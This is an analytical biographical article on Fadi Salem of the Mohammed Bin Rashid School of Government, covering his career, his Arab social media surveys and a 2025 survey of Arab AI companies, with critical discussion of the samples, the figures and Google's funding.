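# Fadi Salem: career and research at the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government

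## Education, posts and international appointments

Fadi Salem is a Syrian computer engineer and public policy researcher who directs policy research at the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government, a teaching and research institution in Dubai. For most of his career he has studied digital government, or how public bodies use information technology to deliver services, make policy and deal with citizens. More recently he has turned to the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), which includes the laws, standards, institutions and practices that guide how people build and use it. He co-edited the Arab Social Media Reports, worked on a survey of AI companies in ten Arab countries, and co-directs GRASP (Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness), a project at the school that maps AI risks to tools and methods for addressing them.

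Most public information about Salem's career comes from biographical notes that he or the school evidently supplied. The fullest is the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government's staff profile, *Dr. Fadi Salem*, which other organisations copy from. The Economic Research Forum's *Fadi Salem*, for instance, repeats several of its sentences almost word for word. Agreement between two such profiles is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate. There is better evidence for his enrolment at Oxford, his appointment to a United Nations committee and his seat on Dubai's AI ethics board, because the institution involved in each case published its own information.

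### The school

The school opened in 2005 as the Dubai School of Government, under the patronage of Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, now the ruler of Dubai and prime minister of the United Arab Emirates. Its *2025 Annual Report* describes it as the first research and teaching institution in the Arab world to focus on governance and public policy. In June 2013, Dubai's crown prince, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, renamed it the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government after his father, as Emirates 24/7 reported in *Hamdan renames DSG after Mohammed* (2013). According to the school's *Dubai School of Government Renamed after Sheikh Mohammed*, he explained the change by praising his father's record in public administration and pointing to the country's recent shift from "e-Government" to "Smart Government". Salem was already researching that subject at the school.

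The Dubai government appoints the people who run the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government. The crown prince appointed its executive president, Ali Sebaa Al Marri, by decree. According to the school's *Dr Ali Sebaa Al Marri Appointed Executive President*, he monitors its activities under policies set by the trustees and the government. The trustees are largely officials too. According to a Dubai Protocol notice of June 2024, the head of the Dubai Government Human Resources Department chairs the board, and the Dubai Digital Authority and the secretariat of the Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, each have a seat. The Digital Authority is responsible for much of what a scholar of digital government in Dubai would want to study. Its seat means the school is not an outsider when it writes about Dubai's policies, though it does not show that any particular finding is skewed.

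The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government describes itself as both a public policy think tank and an academic teaching institution. Teaching involves far more people than research, and most of it is professional training. At the school's twentieth anniversary in October 2025, 75 people received master's degrees in public administration, public policy or innovation management. Over those twenty years, more than 30,000 people had completed its programmes, mostly executive diplomas and short courses, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mansoor bin Mohammed attends MBRSG 12th Masters graduation*. The office also counted more than 600 studies and research papers. Salem's Policy Research Department is part of the school's research side.

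### From Aleppo to Dubai

Salem took a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at Aleppo University and then a master's at the London School of Economics, though the subject of the master's is uncertain. His profile at the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government gives it as Information Systems Management, while *Fadi Salem*, the alumni page of his Oxford college, St Antony's, gives it as Management. A 2025 United Nations biography matches the profile, but it follows the profile's wording so closely that it is hardly independent evidence. Most likely, someone shortened the longer title, which also fits better with his engineering training and later work.

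He first worked in publishing, as an editor of two technology periodicals. FoME's *Fadi Salem*, a 2011 speaker's biography on the site of a German forum for media and development, is the earliest detailed account of these years. It describes the periodicals as pan-Arab and says he edited them for two years. The school's later profile describes them as "leading international" periodicals, but the older, more modest description is probably safer.

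Salem moved from publishing into government, joining the Executive Office of Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, where he advised senior officials on technology policy and the digital economy. He then moved to the Dubai School of Government, sometime between 2005, when it opened, and 2011. By 2011 he was director of the school's Governance and Innovation Program, which he had founded. He also founded its MENA (Middle East and North Africa) Digital Government Program.

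The FoME biography predates his doctorate and does not mention AI. It describes his field as new models of governance and citizen engagement, including electronic government and social media. It lists more than a hundred publications in "peer-reviewed journals and media", which evidently includes journalism as well as scholarship. It also lists an Arabic book he co-edited on the move from electronic government to "information government". By then he was a regular commentator on technology and Middle Eastern politics.

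His titles at the school changed several times after that. In 2017 he was first a research fellow and then director of research and advisory. In March 2019, when Smart Dubai (2019), the agency then running the city's digital programme, published the membership of its new ethics board, he was Director of Policy Research and Future Government. The World Government Summit, an annual conference in Dubai, lists him as director of policy research and senior research fellow on its 2022 speaker's page, *Fadi Salem*. He spoke at the 2023 meeting in a session with the editors of *Agile Government*, a book on public management. By then he was also leading the school's Future Government and Innovation Group, a research team.

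That group seems to have grown into the centre he now heads. At its anniversary in October 2025, the school unveiled a Center for Future of Government Research as part of a new strategy, to develop policies and practical solutions for governments facing digital transformation and AI. The names "Center for Future Government Research" and "Centre for the Future of Government" also occur, and appear to refer to the same body. A newer profile from the Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum Knowledge Foundation credits Salem with a third programme, the AI Governance Initiative, and lists it before the two older ones, which may reflect how the school now wants to present his work.

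Salem is also founding editor-in-chief of the *Dubai Policy Review*, a post he held by February 2023. St Antony's College lists the journal as *The Policy Review*, which may be a newer title or a mistake.

### Harvard, Singapore and Oxford

Salem's connections with Harvard and Singapore date from early in his career. In 2011 he was a fellow of the I+I Policy Research Centre at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, part of the National University of Singapore. By then he was already a former associate of the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research centre at the Harvard Kennedy School. Later profiles give his title there as "research associate", but the 2011 biography has only "associate". He held the Singapore fellowship while directing a programme in Dubai, so it is very unlikely to have been a full-time post abroad.

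Salem enrolled at St Antony's College, Oxford, in 2014, and the Blavatnik School of Government's *Fadi Salem* places him in that year's intake for the DPhil in Public Policy. (DPhil is Oxford's name for the PhD, which is why his profiles use both.) He was still a student when the school reported an honour he received in 2019. By 2022 the World Government Summit was listing him with the doctorate, so he completed it sometime in between.

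Salem was already running a research programme three years before he began his doctorate at Oxford, and in 2019 he was both a doctoral student and a director at the school. He therefore did the early social media research as a practitioner with a master's degree and a background in engineering and publishing. The undated profiles make it easy to credit that work mistakenly to an Oxford-trained policy scholar.

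### The United Nations committee

Salem's most prominent international appointment is to the United Nations Committee of Experts on Public Administration, a technical advisory body of 24 people. The committee studies how governments are organised and run, and recommends improvements that would help development, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Appointment of 24 experts to the Committee of Experts on Public Administration*. It gives non-binding advice to the UN's Economic and Social Council, especially on the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members set for 2030.

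According to UN DESA's *CEPA members (2002-present)*, the Secretary-General nominates 24 experts to the Committee of Experts on Public Administration, and the Economic and Social Council then decides on the appointments. The Secretary-General seeks a range of expertise in public economics, public administration and public finance, and a balance of gender and geography. The Secretary-General's note of 17 July 2025, *Appointment of 24 members to the Committee of Experts on Public Administration* (UN Economic and Social Council, 2025), lists Salem among the nominees. The Council approved all 24 on 30 July, for a term from 1 August 2025 to 31 July 2029. St Antony's College uses a common shorthand in crediting the appointment to the Secretary-General, although the Council made the decision.

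The UN lists Salem under Syria, though his career has been in Dubai. Members serve in a personal capacity, so he does not represent Syria, the UAE or the school. He is the first member listed under Syria in the membership lists that UN DESA publishes, which go back to 2002. He is one of sixteen new members in the present group and one of two members from Arab countries, the other being Sherifa Fouad Sherif of Cairo University. Other members include Helen Margetts of Oxford, a leading scholar of digital government, and Eduardo Araral, who leads work on AI and public policy at the Lee Kuan Yew School in Singapore, where Salem was previously based.

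The UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration discussed the growing use of AI in the public sector at its 2025 session, before Salem became a member. It thought AI could cut costs and improve services and decisions, but with ethical, regulatory and operational risks. It pointed to risk-based approaches, in which a government first tries AI where the benefit is high and the possible harm is low. The first regular session of Salem's term had a broader theme, rebuilding trust and revitalising institutions. UN Web TV's *25th session of the Committee of Experts on Public Administration* places it in New York from 13 to 17 April 2026.

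The Secretary-General's note is good evidence that Salem was nominated, but it is no better evidence than the school's profile for other details of his life. The UN issued the biographies "without formal editing", and Salem's biography lists five of his board and expert-group memberships in the same order as the school does. It also uses the title "Professor Salem", which the school's page does not.

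### Other boards and honours

Salem's earliest AI appointment with a firm date is to the AI Ethics Advisory Board, which Smart Dubai convened in March 2019. Its remit is to explore how AI ethics applies in practice in Dubai and to advise on moving from "soft regulation" (guidance without legal force) to responsible innovation. An assistant director general of Smart Dubai chaired it, and two more of the agency's staff were members. Salem thus advises the government as a member of a board led by officials, and officials also oversee the school where he does research. The board now comes under the Dubai Digital Authority, and he was still a member in February 2023, according to a later speaker page from the World Government Summit, *Fadi Salem*.

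In 2019 Apolitical, a learning network for public servants, put Salem on its list of the 100 Most Influential People in Digital Government. The list drew on 500 nominations from governments, international organisations and universities, not on any measured effect on policy. His inclusion suggests that people in the field knew his name. Nearly every profile of him since then has mentioned the listing.

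By 2022 Salem had joined an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) expert group on the governance implications of AI. ISO writes voluntary technical standards, and the group is part of SC 42, its subcommittee on AI. He also sat on the World Government Summit's council for the sixteenth Sustainable Development Goal, which concerns peace, justice and strong institutions, and was a trustee of Jusoor, a charity that Syrian expatriates founded. The school's profile lists him as a member of an expert panel for Open Loop, a Meta-backed programme that tests rules for new technologies. According to St Antony's College, the engineers' association IEEE has certified him as a lead assessor of AI ethics.

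By 2023, Salem was on the board of the Digital Government Society, an international association of researchers. He has since helped to found its chapter on AI and government. The society's *"Artificial Intelligence & Government" Chapter* lists him as chair, along with five other founding members from universities in North America and Europe. St Antony's College calls the same post "president". The chapter covers both how governments use AI and how public authorities govern it, and it plans seminars, research tracks and shared datasets for scholars and officials.

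Salem also co-chairs the SPARK-AI Alliance of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The UK National Commission for UNESCO's *Equpping policymakers for the AI-Era* describes the alliance as a network of UNESCO and more than 50 organisations that train public administrators. The alliance helped develop a free online course on AI and digital transformation in government, which UNESCO and Oxford's Saïd Business School scheduled to launch on 10 November 2025. The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government, whose centre currently leads the alliance, also offers a programme on the subject with the same partners. The programme is taught entirely in Arabic and uses case studies chosen for Arab public employees.

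## Research on social media and digital government

Salem began studying social media because he was interested in how governments deal with the public. In 2011 the programme he directed at the Dubai School of Government began a series on social networks in the Arab region. The first issue, the *Arab Social Media Report* (2011), was part of a larger project on using technology to involve people in policymaking. It was published as protests were spreading from Tunisia to Egypt, and journalists soon turned to its researchers for explanations of the revolutions.

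Salem did the early work with colleagues. Racha Mourtada, a research associate in the programme, was lead author of the second issue and joined him in two long press interviews about the findings. She and Salem wrote the third issue with other colleagues. Salem wrote the seventh alone in 2017. By then, his research had moved from how people used social media to how governments could use the data.

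### What the reports counted

For the first issue, the researchers counted Facebook users in 22 Arab countries, plus Iran and Israel, and compared the counts with age, sex, national income and internet freedom. About 75% of users were between 15 and 29, and men outnumbered women by roughly two to one, although the numbers were about equal worldwide. Salem told Knowledge at Wharton, an American business school's online journal, in early 2011 that one surprise was that internet freedom had no relation to Facebook penetration (users as a share of the population). The United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Qatar did not rate highly for internet freedom, yet had some of the highest penetration in the world. But they are also rich, and Mourtada said in the same interview that richer countries generally had more Facebook users, so wealth may have outweighed censorship.

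Facebook user figures count accounts, and one person can have several. In Djibouti and Iraq, Facebook penetration was higher than internet penetration, which should not be possible. Mourtada thought people must be connecting by mobile phone, and Salem pointed out that a large family might share one connection. Duplicate accounts could also explain it. In a second interview with Knowledge at Wharton, in 2012, Salem said that in Syria "probably everyone has two accounts", one of them "just in case". In his 2017 survey, 34% of respondents had more than one Facebook account. If duplicate accounts were nearly as common in 2011, the early reports overstated how many people were on Facebook.

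However, the growth is too large for duplicates alone to explain. The second issue counted 27.7 million Facebook users in the Arab countries, and by May 2012 there were 43 million. A later report in the series, covered by TechPlugged, counted about 82 million Facebook users and 5.8 million active Twitter users. Salem thought the change in users' language mattered more than the totals. At the start of 2011 most users wrote in English, and by 2012 most preferred Arabic, which he took as a sign that social media had spread from a well-educated elite to the general public.

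User numbers don't measure opinion, so the team added opinion surveys. The third issue, the Dubai School of Government's *The Role of Social Media in Arab Women's Empowerment*, combined platform data from mid-2011 with a regional survey. Women had been prominent in the uprisings but made up only a third of Facebook users. Salem said that, according to the survey, this was mainly because of the social and cultural barriers that also kept women out of politics and work.

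Salem also said the surveys showed that men and women who used social media gave much the same answers about women's issues, while people who did not use it were divided. He called this an "equalizing factor" and suggested that opinions snowball as people see what others think. Mourtada's explanation was that users tended to have similar education and technical skill, in which case they may have agreed before they joined. A survey taken at one moment is not enough to distinguish the two explanations, but hers needs fewer assumptions.

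The later report that TechPlugged covered was closer to the programme's original interest in government. About 42% of respondents said that civic organisations in their country were using social media to deliver services the government did not provide. This figure reflects what respondents had noticed, not how many such services existed or how well they worked.

### The 2011 protest survey

The second issue, the Dubai School of Government's *Civil Movements* (2011), bears most directly on the uprisings. It added Twitter to the counts and Turkey to the list of countries, and its 29 pages include 31 graphs and 19 tables. In March 2011, weeks after the Egyptian and Tunisian presidents lost power, the researchers also surveyed Facebook users in those two countries.

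Press accounts of the main result differ. According to Al Bawaba's *Arab Facebook users reach 27.7 million*, around 85% of respondents thought people in their country had used social media during the movements mainly for purposes such as organising and spreading information. Huang (2011), reporting for the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, wrote that nearly nine in ten said they themselves were using Facebook to organise protests or raise awareness of them. Someone who only watched the protests from home could agree with the first statement but would have to deny the second. The first is the safer reading because it is the weaker claim, and if it is correct, the survey cannot show how many respondents organised anything.

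The respondents were also unusual because few Egyptians used Facebook. Salem put the number at about 4 million, or roughly 5% of the population, and they were mostly young. A year later he gave the figure for the end of 2010 as 2 million. The survey therefore left out about 95% of Egyptians, including most of the poorer people whom, as Mourtada said, a popular uprising has to draw in. The timing matters too, because both movements had won by March, and people who have just helped to bring down a government, or watched their friends do it, may well remember their tools as more decisive than they were.

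Salem answered the objection about numbers by telling Knowledge at Wharton that if 5 million people were on Facebook, and each had five or six people in their offline circle, about 30 million would know what was happening. This estimate assumes that the circles don't overlap. The users were largely of one generation and had friends and relatives in common, so 30 million is an upper limit and probably much too high. But Salem also said that a turnout of 100,000 would have been enough, and news could have reached that many people even if his estimate was several times too large. The estimate doesn't explain why people who heard about a protest would take the risk of going.

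Huang also reported that all but one of the protests called for on Facebook took place. These protests might have happened anyway, because organisers tend to call protests when people are already angry. The number of Facebook accounts in Tunisia grew by nearly 10% during the unrest, so evidently people also joined Facebook because of the protests.

Salem named two failed calls to protest, in Algeria and Syria, which suggests that the tally of one failure depends on the period covered or on what counts as a protest. Algeria had many Facebook users. In Syria nobody came, mainly, he said, because the organisers were unknown people outside the country, whereas the Egyptian organisers had been activists for at least a year and people trusted them. He also mentioned timing and the low number of Facebook users in Syria, but mass protests began there in March 2011 anyway, so low Facebook use did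 not prevent an uprising. His point about trust is more convincing, and it implies that the organisers mattered more than the platform.

The researchers made more cautious claims about social media than many headlines did. Mourtada called social media "perhaps the catalyst" of the unrest, not its instigator, and warned against crediting the tools with too much power. Salem noted that Tunisians had passed videos from phone to phone by Bluetooth, without using the internet. Lawrence Pintak, a former Middle East correspondent for CBS News, told the same journal that social media had helped activists coordinate, but television had brought the masses out in Egypt.

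In *Blogs and Bullets II*, an independent study for the United States Institute of Peace, scholars at George Washington University and American University analysed clicks on links shortened with the service bit.ly. They found that these links did more to spread news of the protests outside the region than to rally people inside it. The study does not refute the Dubai survey, because shortened links are a poor guide to what Egyptians were discussing in Arabic in Facebook groups. But it measured behaviour, while the survey recorded opinions, and it is a good reason not to treat Facebook's part in the uprisings as settled.

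Six in ten survey respondents in both countries said that blocking the internet had helped the movements by spurring protesters to more decisive and creative action. Salem said in 2012 that shutting down the network had pushed people into the streets, and that other governments in the region had concluded that shutdowns were not worth it. His programme had some stake in that conclusion, since it was helping governments write guidelines to encourage official use of social media.

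Salem's view of how governments would respond to social media changed quickly. In early 2011 he called censorship "useless" and thought it almost impossible to block or even monitor so many connections. He expected governments to waste less effort on control and start consulting the public, though he also predicted that every country would try to infiltrate the platforms. A year later he described "more subtle regulation", in which officials monitored social media, handled cases one by one and kept most of their reactions quiet. He thought the authorities in Syria and Bahrain, where opinion about the government was split, could go further because they had supporters to rely on.

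### Bots, data and privacy in 2017

In *Social Media and the Internet of Things*, Salem (2017) asked whether the data that social media users leave behind could guide policy in the Arab countries, and what worried the public about it. The Internet of Things is the growing collection of everyday objects, from televisions to cars, that connect to the internet and generate data. The report drew on an online survey across the 22 Arab countries, which reached 19,000 internet users, according to The National's *Rise of social media enables better policymaking but privacy concerns remain*.

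In its introduction, Salem wrote that bots, or automated accounts, used machine learning to gather people's views and then influence them. He thought they had "arguably" played a key role in shaping opinion around the world, and that false news "may have" manipulated beliefs on a large scale. His caution was sensible, as he offered no measurement of either effect. In the 2011 interview, he had talked mostly about young people using the platforms against their governments. Now, in remarks quoted by The National, he described government uses ranging from "benign and positive" to "manipulative and aggressive".

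In much of the report, Salem warned officials against treating social media as an opinion poll. He argued that the data can misrepresent a population even when 90% of it is on social media. In his survey, 46% of respondents had more than one account on at least one platform, and they might present themselves differently on each account. About 15% admitted to giving false personal details, most often a false name. The true share is probably higher, since another 9% declined to answer and people who hide their identity online have little reason to admit it in an online survey.

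Self-censorship is a worse problem, because nobody can correct for opinions that people never post. About 58% of respondents said they used social media to express views on government policies or services. But when asked what they did if they were unhappy with a policy, only 29% said they gave their opinion openly. Another 24% said they censored themselves, and others used sarcasm or hints, which software interprets poorly. A government that measured satisfaction from these posts would tend to overestimate it.

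The survey also asked people what they thought of specific ways governments might use social media. The table combines strong and qualified answers on each side and leaves out neutral ones.

| Government practice | Reject | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Using bots or paid users to influence opinion | 67% | 12% |
| Tracking people's location | 60% | 21% |
| Predicting a person's future behaviour | 52% | 21% |
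| Analysing people's sentiments | 44% | 25% |
| Analysing general trends in public data | 21% | 53% |

Resistance rose as the practice became more personal or more manipulative, but the answers changed sharply when the question mentioned a benefit. Tracking location through social media to develop better transport policies had 68% support. Even "mass surveillance" of social media data had 64% support when its stated purpose was better safety and security policy. Respondents had to assume that the benefit would follow, which a wary citizen would doubt. The high figures therefore show support for good results, and are weak grounds for a government to start tracking people in the hope of producing them.

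According to Gulf News' *Should social media data influence policy making in the region*, Salem wanted people to know who was using their data and to be able to remove it, under data laws with a clear code of conduct. He offered the UAE as an example of a country actively trying to base policy on data, and cited its data law, which combined public access to government data with privacy measures. He said other countries' progress would depend on how much each government was willing to invest in changing its own culture.

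### The Arab World Online and its projections

Salem's second report of the year, *The Arab World Online 2017*, widened the subject to digital technology in general. Salem (2017) surveyed about 20,000 people on how they used the internet and what they thought of newer technologies. According to TahawulTech's *Arab World Online 2017 report released* (2017), these included AI applications such as online bots and self-driving vehicles. AI was still only one of many topics. About 7% of respondents owned a virtual assistant such as Amazon Alexa, while 94% had a smartphone.

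The sample was large but skewed. Three quarters of respondents were men and a quarter were unemployed. The school had produced the report with Bayt.com, a jobs website, and 77% of respondents said they looked for jobs online every month, slightly more than the share who used the internet for work. Many of them very likely came through the site. A sample of 20,000 makes the random error tiny but does not reduce this kind of bias. Even so, it is striking that only a third of these heavy internet users used government services online in a given month, although Salem wrote in the introduction that a growing number of the region's governments had reached "advanced levels of digital maturity".

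In the report, Salem projected mobile penetration of 100%, social media penetration of 80% and a billion personal devices online for 2021. He repeated these projections in December 2018 in *Cybersecurity Threats in the Arab Region* (Salem, 2018), a set of slides for a United Nations meeting. The slides also gave a total of 208 million internet users by 2021, which is hard to reconcile with the social media figure if both refer to people. According to Eye of Riyadh's *Over 460 million internet devices in the Arab world*, the report put internet users at 42% of the population in 2017 and projected 49% for 2020. If only about half the population were online in 2020, social media could not reach 80% of people a year later.

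The projections count accounts and subscriptions, so one person with a Facebook, a Twitter and an Instagram account adds three to the total. Likewise, 100% mobile penetration means there are as many subscriptions as people, not that everyone has a phone. Twelve Arab countries had passed that mark by 2017, and a third of the survey's respondents owned more than one smartphone.

Later surveys of people are therefore a poor test of the 80% figure, but they can help test Salem's forecast for internet use. The 2024-2025 Arab Opinion Index, a large public opinion survey, found that 82% of people in the region used the internet and 68% did so almost daily, according to *Social Media Use, Trust, and Surveillance in the Arab Region*. Salem had projected far less, 49%, for 2020. Several more years of growth account for part of the gap, and the index covered 15 countries, while he had counted 22. Even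 so, his forecast was probably too cautious.

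## Research on AI companies and government use of AI in Arab countries

AI was a minor topic in Salem's 2017 surveys of the Arab public, but by the mid-2020s it was one of his main subjects, and his team was also surveying companies. For *Bridging the AI Divide*, Alkhoudi, Shaer and Salem surveyed 327 AI and digital businesses in ten Arab countries about how they use AI, what holds them back and what they want from their governments. The firms were small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), including start-ups selling AI products and older businesses adopting AI.

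The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government published the report in October 2025 and launched it on 8 December at a United Nations forum on public administration, which the school hosted in Dubai. Salma Alkhoudi, the first author, led the research. She and Sarah Shaer were research fellows at the school, and Salem directed the department that produced the study. The report's arguments belong to all three authors, so Salem's own views are easier to find in his public statements.

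### The sample

The survey covered the six Gulf states and four other Arab countries:

| Country | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 25.1% |
| Saudi Arabia | 16.8% |
| Morocco | 16.5% |
| Bahrain | 8.6% |
| Jordan | 8.0% |
| Qatar | 6.4% |
| Kuwait | 6.1% |
| Egypt | 5.8% |
| Oman | 5.2% |
| Tunisia | 1.5% |

About two thirds of the firms surveyed were in the Gulf, so the report's phrase "broad regional representation" overstates its coverage. More of the firms were in Bahrain than in Egypt, a country of over 100 million people, and about five were in Tunisia. The regional averages therefore mostly describe Gulf companies. The survey also left out Syria, Iraq, Libya, Yemen and Sudan, so the divide in the report's title is probably wider than the survey measured.

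Alkhoudi and colleagues do not explain how they found the firms, how many they approached or how many refused. In December 2024, Salem chaired a panel on the study at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy. He said that some companies were reluctant to share their problems even with researchers, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #100 Integrating the Global South in Global AI Governance* (2024). The companies that took part may have been more confident than the rest.

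The researchers also held dozens of interviews, along with policy roundtables and workshops. One founder told them that only people with a lot of capital and the visas or passports to travel could compete with foreign companies, even at home.

### What the companies reported

About 69% of firms rated their country's AI ecosystem (its infrastructure, funding, talent and policies) as good or excellent, and more than two thirds were optimistic about the next five years. About 88% said they had the skilled AI staff they needed, but the authors doubt this figure because a firm running one small trial may feel well staffed with two or three specialists. Only about a third of firms rated the supply of talent in their country positively.

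Firms rated access to funding worse than any other part of the ecosystem. Of their answers about funding sources, 23.5% were venture capital or individual investors, 23.7% were corporate partnerships and 15.1% were personal loans. The shares for venture capital and corporate funding were higher in the UAE. In *The Artificial Intelligence SMEs Ecosystem in the UAE*, a separate report from April 2025, Alkhoudi, Shaer and Salem put venture capital and corporate investment at about 30% each among the 81 firms there. The regional averages include those 81 firms, so the figure for the other nine countries must be nearer 21%.

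Several of the regional report's percentages are easy to misread. The researchers asked firms to pick the three government actions that would help them most. The leading choices were investment in research and development (25.5%), AI education and training (24.4%), clear and supportive AI regulation (22.3%) and financial incentives such as tax breaks (17.9%). Because each firm had three choices, shares of firms would add up to about 300% across all the options. The top four add up to only 90%, so the figures are almost certainly shares of all the choices made. If so, up to two thirds of firms may have asked for clear regulation, not the "nearly one-quarter" in the report.

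The percentages for funding and infrastructure also appear to be shares of all the choices selected, so their order is more informative than their size. The cost of electricity came first among infrastructure problems, followed by unreliable and expensive internet connections.

Cybersecurity was the most common concern. About 33% of firms were extremely concerned and another 46% somewhat concerned, which matches the 258 firms Alkhoudi reported in her preliminary results at the forum. The question was about regulatory and ethical issues, so some firms may have been worried about cybersecurity laws and others about hackers. Data privacy was a concern for 77% of firms.

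About 73% of the firms said they had at least partly adopted risk assessments for their AI systems. A quarter said they had fully adopted evaluation by an outside party, about 42% had partly adopted it, and 11.6% had not started. The companies were describing their own conduct, which may be worse than they reported.

Nearly 94% had registered no patents or other intellectual property abroad, and about 43% said that someone had copied or misused their digital assets. The 43% figure may cover anything from a stolen algorithm to copied web content.

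### Conflicts between national rules

The researchers asked whether firms had faced conflicting or incompatible regulations between countries in the region. In the final results, 31.5% said yes, 58.6% said no and 9.9% were unsure. The report concludes that "roughly one-third of firms operating across borders" have this difficulty, but the 31.5% is a share of all surveyed firms, including those that had never operated abroad.

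Alkhoudi had pointed out the problem herself at the forum, where she said that the vast majority of the firms answering no were too small to have tried expanding abroad. She gave no exact number. Of every 1,000 firms, 586 said no and 315 said yes. If, for example, three quarters of the firms answering no had never tried to expand, excluding them would leave about 146. If the unsure firms were also excluded, 315 of the remaining 461, or 68%, would have met conflicting rules.

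If half of the firms answering no had never tried to expand, the share would be 52%, and if nine in ten had never tried, it would be 84%. These estimates assume that every firm answering yes had tried. Some may have given up after reading about another country's rules, though the conflict would still have kept them from expanding. Conflicting rules are therefore probably a problem for more than half of the firms that want to grow across the region, which makes the case for regional cooperation stronger than the one presented in the report.

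### Too much regulation or too little certainty?

Alkhoudi concluded at the forum that the region "isn't suffering from over-regulation, it's suffering from regulatory uncertainty." She said few firms felt overwhelmed by regulation, since most rated their country's rules between neutral and supportive on a scale from very restrictive to very supportive. In interviews, however, she said companies reported struggling to work out where the rules were heading. A firm that cannot guess what the law will require next year may put off a product, even if today's law allows it.

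There is fairly good evidence that firms do not feel over-regulated. When asked about the benefits of regulation, they credited it with making AI more secure and trustworthy (29.1%) and with opening markets (28.1%). But firms that are content with the rules may still be held back by something other than uncertainty, such as a lack of money.

The survey's most direct evidence on regulatory uncertainty comes from a question about obstacles to meeting AI ethics and compliance standards. About 63% of firms cited regulatory uncertainty as a limit and about 60% cited their budgets, but 16% said budgets limited them highly, twice the share for uncertainty. The question does not measure whether uncertainty slows investment or growth.

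Firms' complaints about existing regulation fit the argument less well. The most common were higher costs (22.6%) and slower innovation (21.2%). Clear rules can cause both problems, but so can unclear rules, which companies pay lawyers to interpret, and the survey cannot separate the two causes.

Some of the uncertainty may also come from firms not knowing the rules. Only 31 firms said they knew their country's data regulations very well, while 133 said so of its AI regulations. The higher figure for AI is odd, because governments in the region had mostly issued AI strategies and principles, not binding laws. The authors suggest that well-publicised national strategies explain the difference. Governments can publicise rules that firms don't know, but publicity won't help where the rules are unfinished. Martin Roeske, a Google official on the forum panel, said, for example, that countries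 had passed data privacy laws without the detailed regulations companies need to apply them.

Overall, the data support a weaker claim than Alkhoudi's. Most firms do not feel over-regulated, and many find the rules hard to predict, but a shortage of money is at least as serious a problem.

### Advice to governments

The advice in *Bridging the AI Divide* largely responds to the companies' complaints. Alkhoudi and colleagues want governments to explain their AI policies better, simplify compliance and align their rules more closely, perhaps through the Gulf Cooperation Council. They also recommend cheaper and more reliable power and internet, possibly with shared computing facilities, and stronger protection of intellectual property. They suggest guidelines, incentives and affordable outside audits to improve ethical practice.

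They also advise countries to concentrate on AI tools for regional problems rather than compete in building large general-purpose models. That is reasonable for most of the ten countries, although the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have already built Arabic language models. The advice to spend more on research and tax breaks has weaker support, because companies that would receive public money have a reason to ask for it. In February 2026 the school followed the report with a policy roadmap, *Charting AI Governance Future in the Arab Region*, which covers similar topics.

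The three authors recommended that the UAE create an independent national ethics advisory council drawing on universities, research centres and start-ups. Salem already sits on Dubai's AI ethics board, which government officials lead.

### Google's part in the research

Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funded the study with a grant from its Digital Futures Fund. The authors describe themselves as "independent researchers" and say that their views are not necessarily those of the school or Google.org. But Roeske, Google's director of government affairs and public policy for the region, thanked Salem at the forum for "this research that we've done together". Another Google official praised the study in the launch statement from the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government (2025).

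Google also helped the researchers reach policymakers. According to Google's *Powering Responsible AI Policy Across MENA* (2025), Salem and Alkhoudi presented their work to regulators at the company's London offices and called for more regional alignment, compatible rules and ethical safeguards.

The study recommends clear and similar rules across countries, which suits its funder, Google, because it sells the same services in many of them. But small firms benefit from such rules for the same reason, and some passages in the report are ones Google would probably not have chosen. According to the report, a few large technology companies control most AI platforms, datasets and patents, and such companies can influence the rules. A funder's influence is more likely to show in the choice of questions. The survey's listed topics range from funding to ethics, but they do not include dependence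 on large foreign AI companies.

### Salem on Arab inclusion

Salem chaired the forum panel and mostly asked questions, but he also said that the region had not achieved proper inclusion in the digital age. He described global discussion of AI governance as "more of an elite club". Some countries were excluded even though they had something to offer, he said, while the participants made decisions on AI safety, standards and ethics that would affect the excluded countries.

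Salem placed some of the blame within the region. He said that government data there was not yet open enough, which limited what developers could build. Officials in many countries also needed training, and language barriers and lack of money kept some of them out of international meetings. He suggested that schools of government could help by training senior people, a service his own school sells.

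Experts interviewed by Alkhoudi about the same problem said that Arab countries could attend global forums, but that other participants did not always take them seriously and often only one Arab country came. Nibal Idlebi, of the UN's regional commission for Western Asia, attributed the problem to the technology gap between rich and poor countries, and wanted developing regions to agree on common positions. An adviser from the IEEE pointed out that anyone could join its working groups on standards, and asked how people in the region could expect the technology to reflect their values if they did not contribute.

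Roeske was more optimistic. He thought the region was getting a lot right, and that waiting to see how people used AI before passing binding laws was not necessarily bad. Salem questioned that approach, asking whether rapid adoption without ethical standards or regulation could create victims. The published transcript puts two of Roeske's answers under Salem's name, including a defence of Google's AI principles that refers to "our CEO".

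### The AI Atlas and training for public employees

In the survey, companies described their own use of AI. In November 2026, during Dubai Future Week, the research centre that Salem heads presented a prototype of a newer project, the AI Atlas, which would map AI uses in government as well as business. According to *«محمد بن راشد للإدارة الحكومية» تطلق برامج بحثية وتدريبية بشراكات دولية* (2026), an article in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, users will be able to search an interactive dashboard by organisation, sector and stage of adoption. The centre also intends to assess the ethics of each project and its actual and possible effects.

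The Dubai Future Foundation supports the Atlas through the emirate's research, development and innovation programme, and the centre is working on it with Stanford researchers and public and private bodies in Dubai. Those partners should help the centre find projects that an outsider would miss. But officials oversee the school, and public bodies seldom want to publicise their failures. The Atlas will be much more useful if it includes AI projects that a government department abandoned or that harmed someone.

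Salem told the newspaper that the centre was building on more than 20 years of research at the school. Besides the Atlas, he mentioned a project that tracks AI safety worldwide and research programmes with Google, Microsoft and Meta, three companies that would be subject to the AI policies the centre studies. The programmes cover AI adoption, digital transformation and the safety of society in the digital age.

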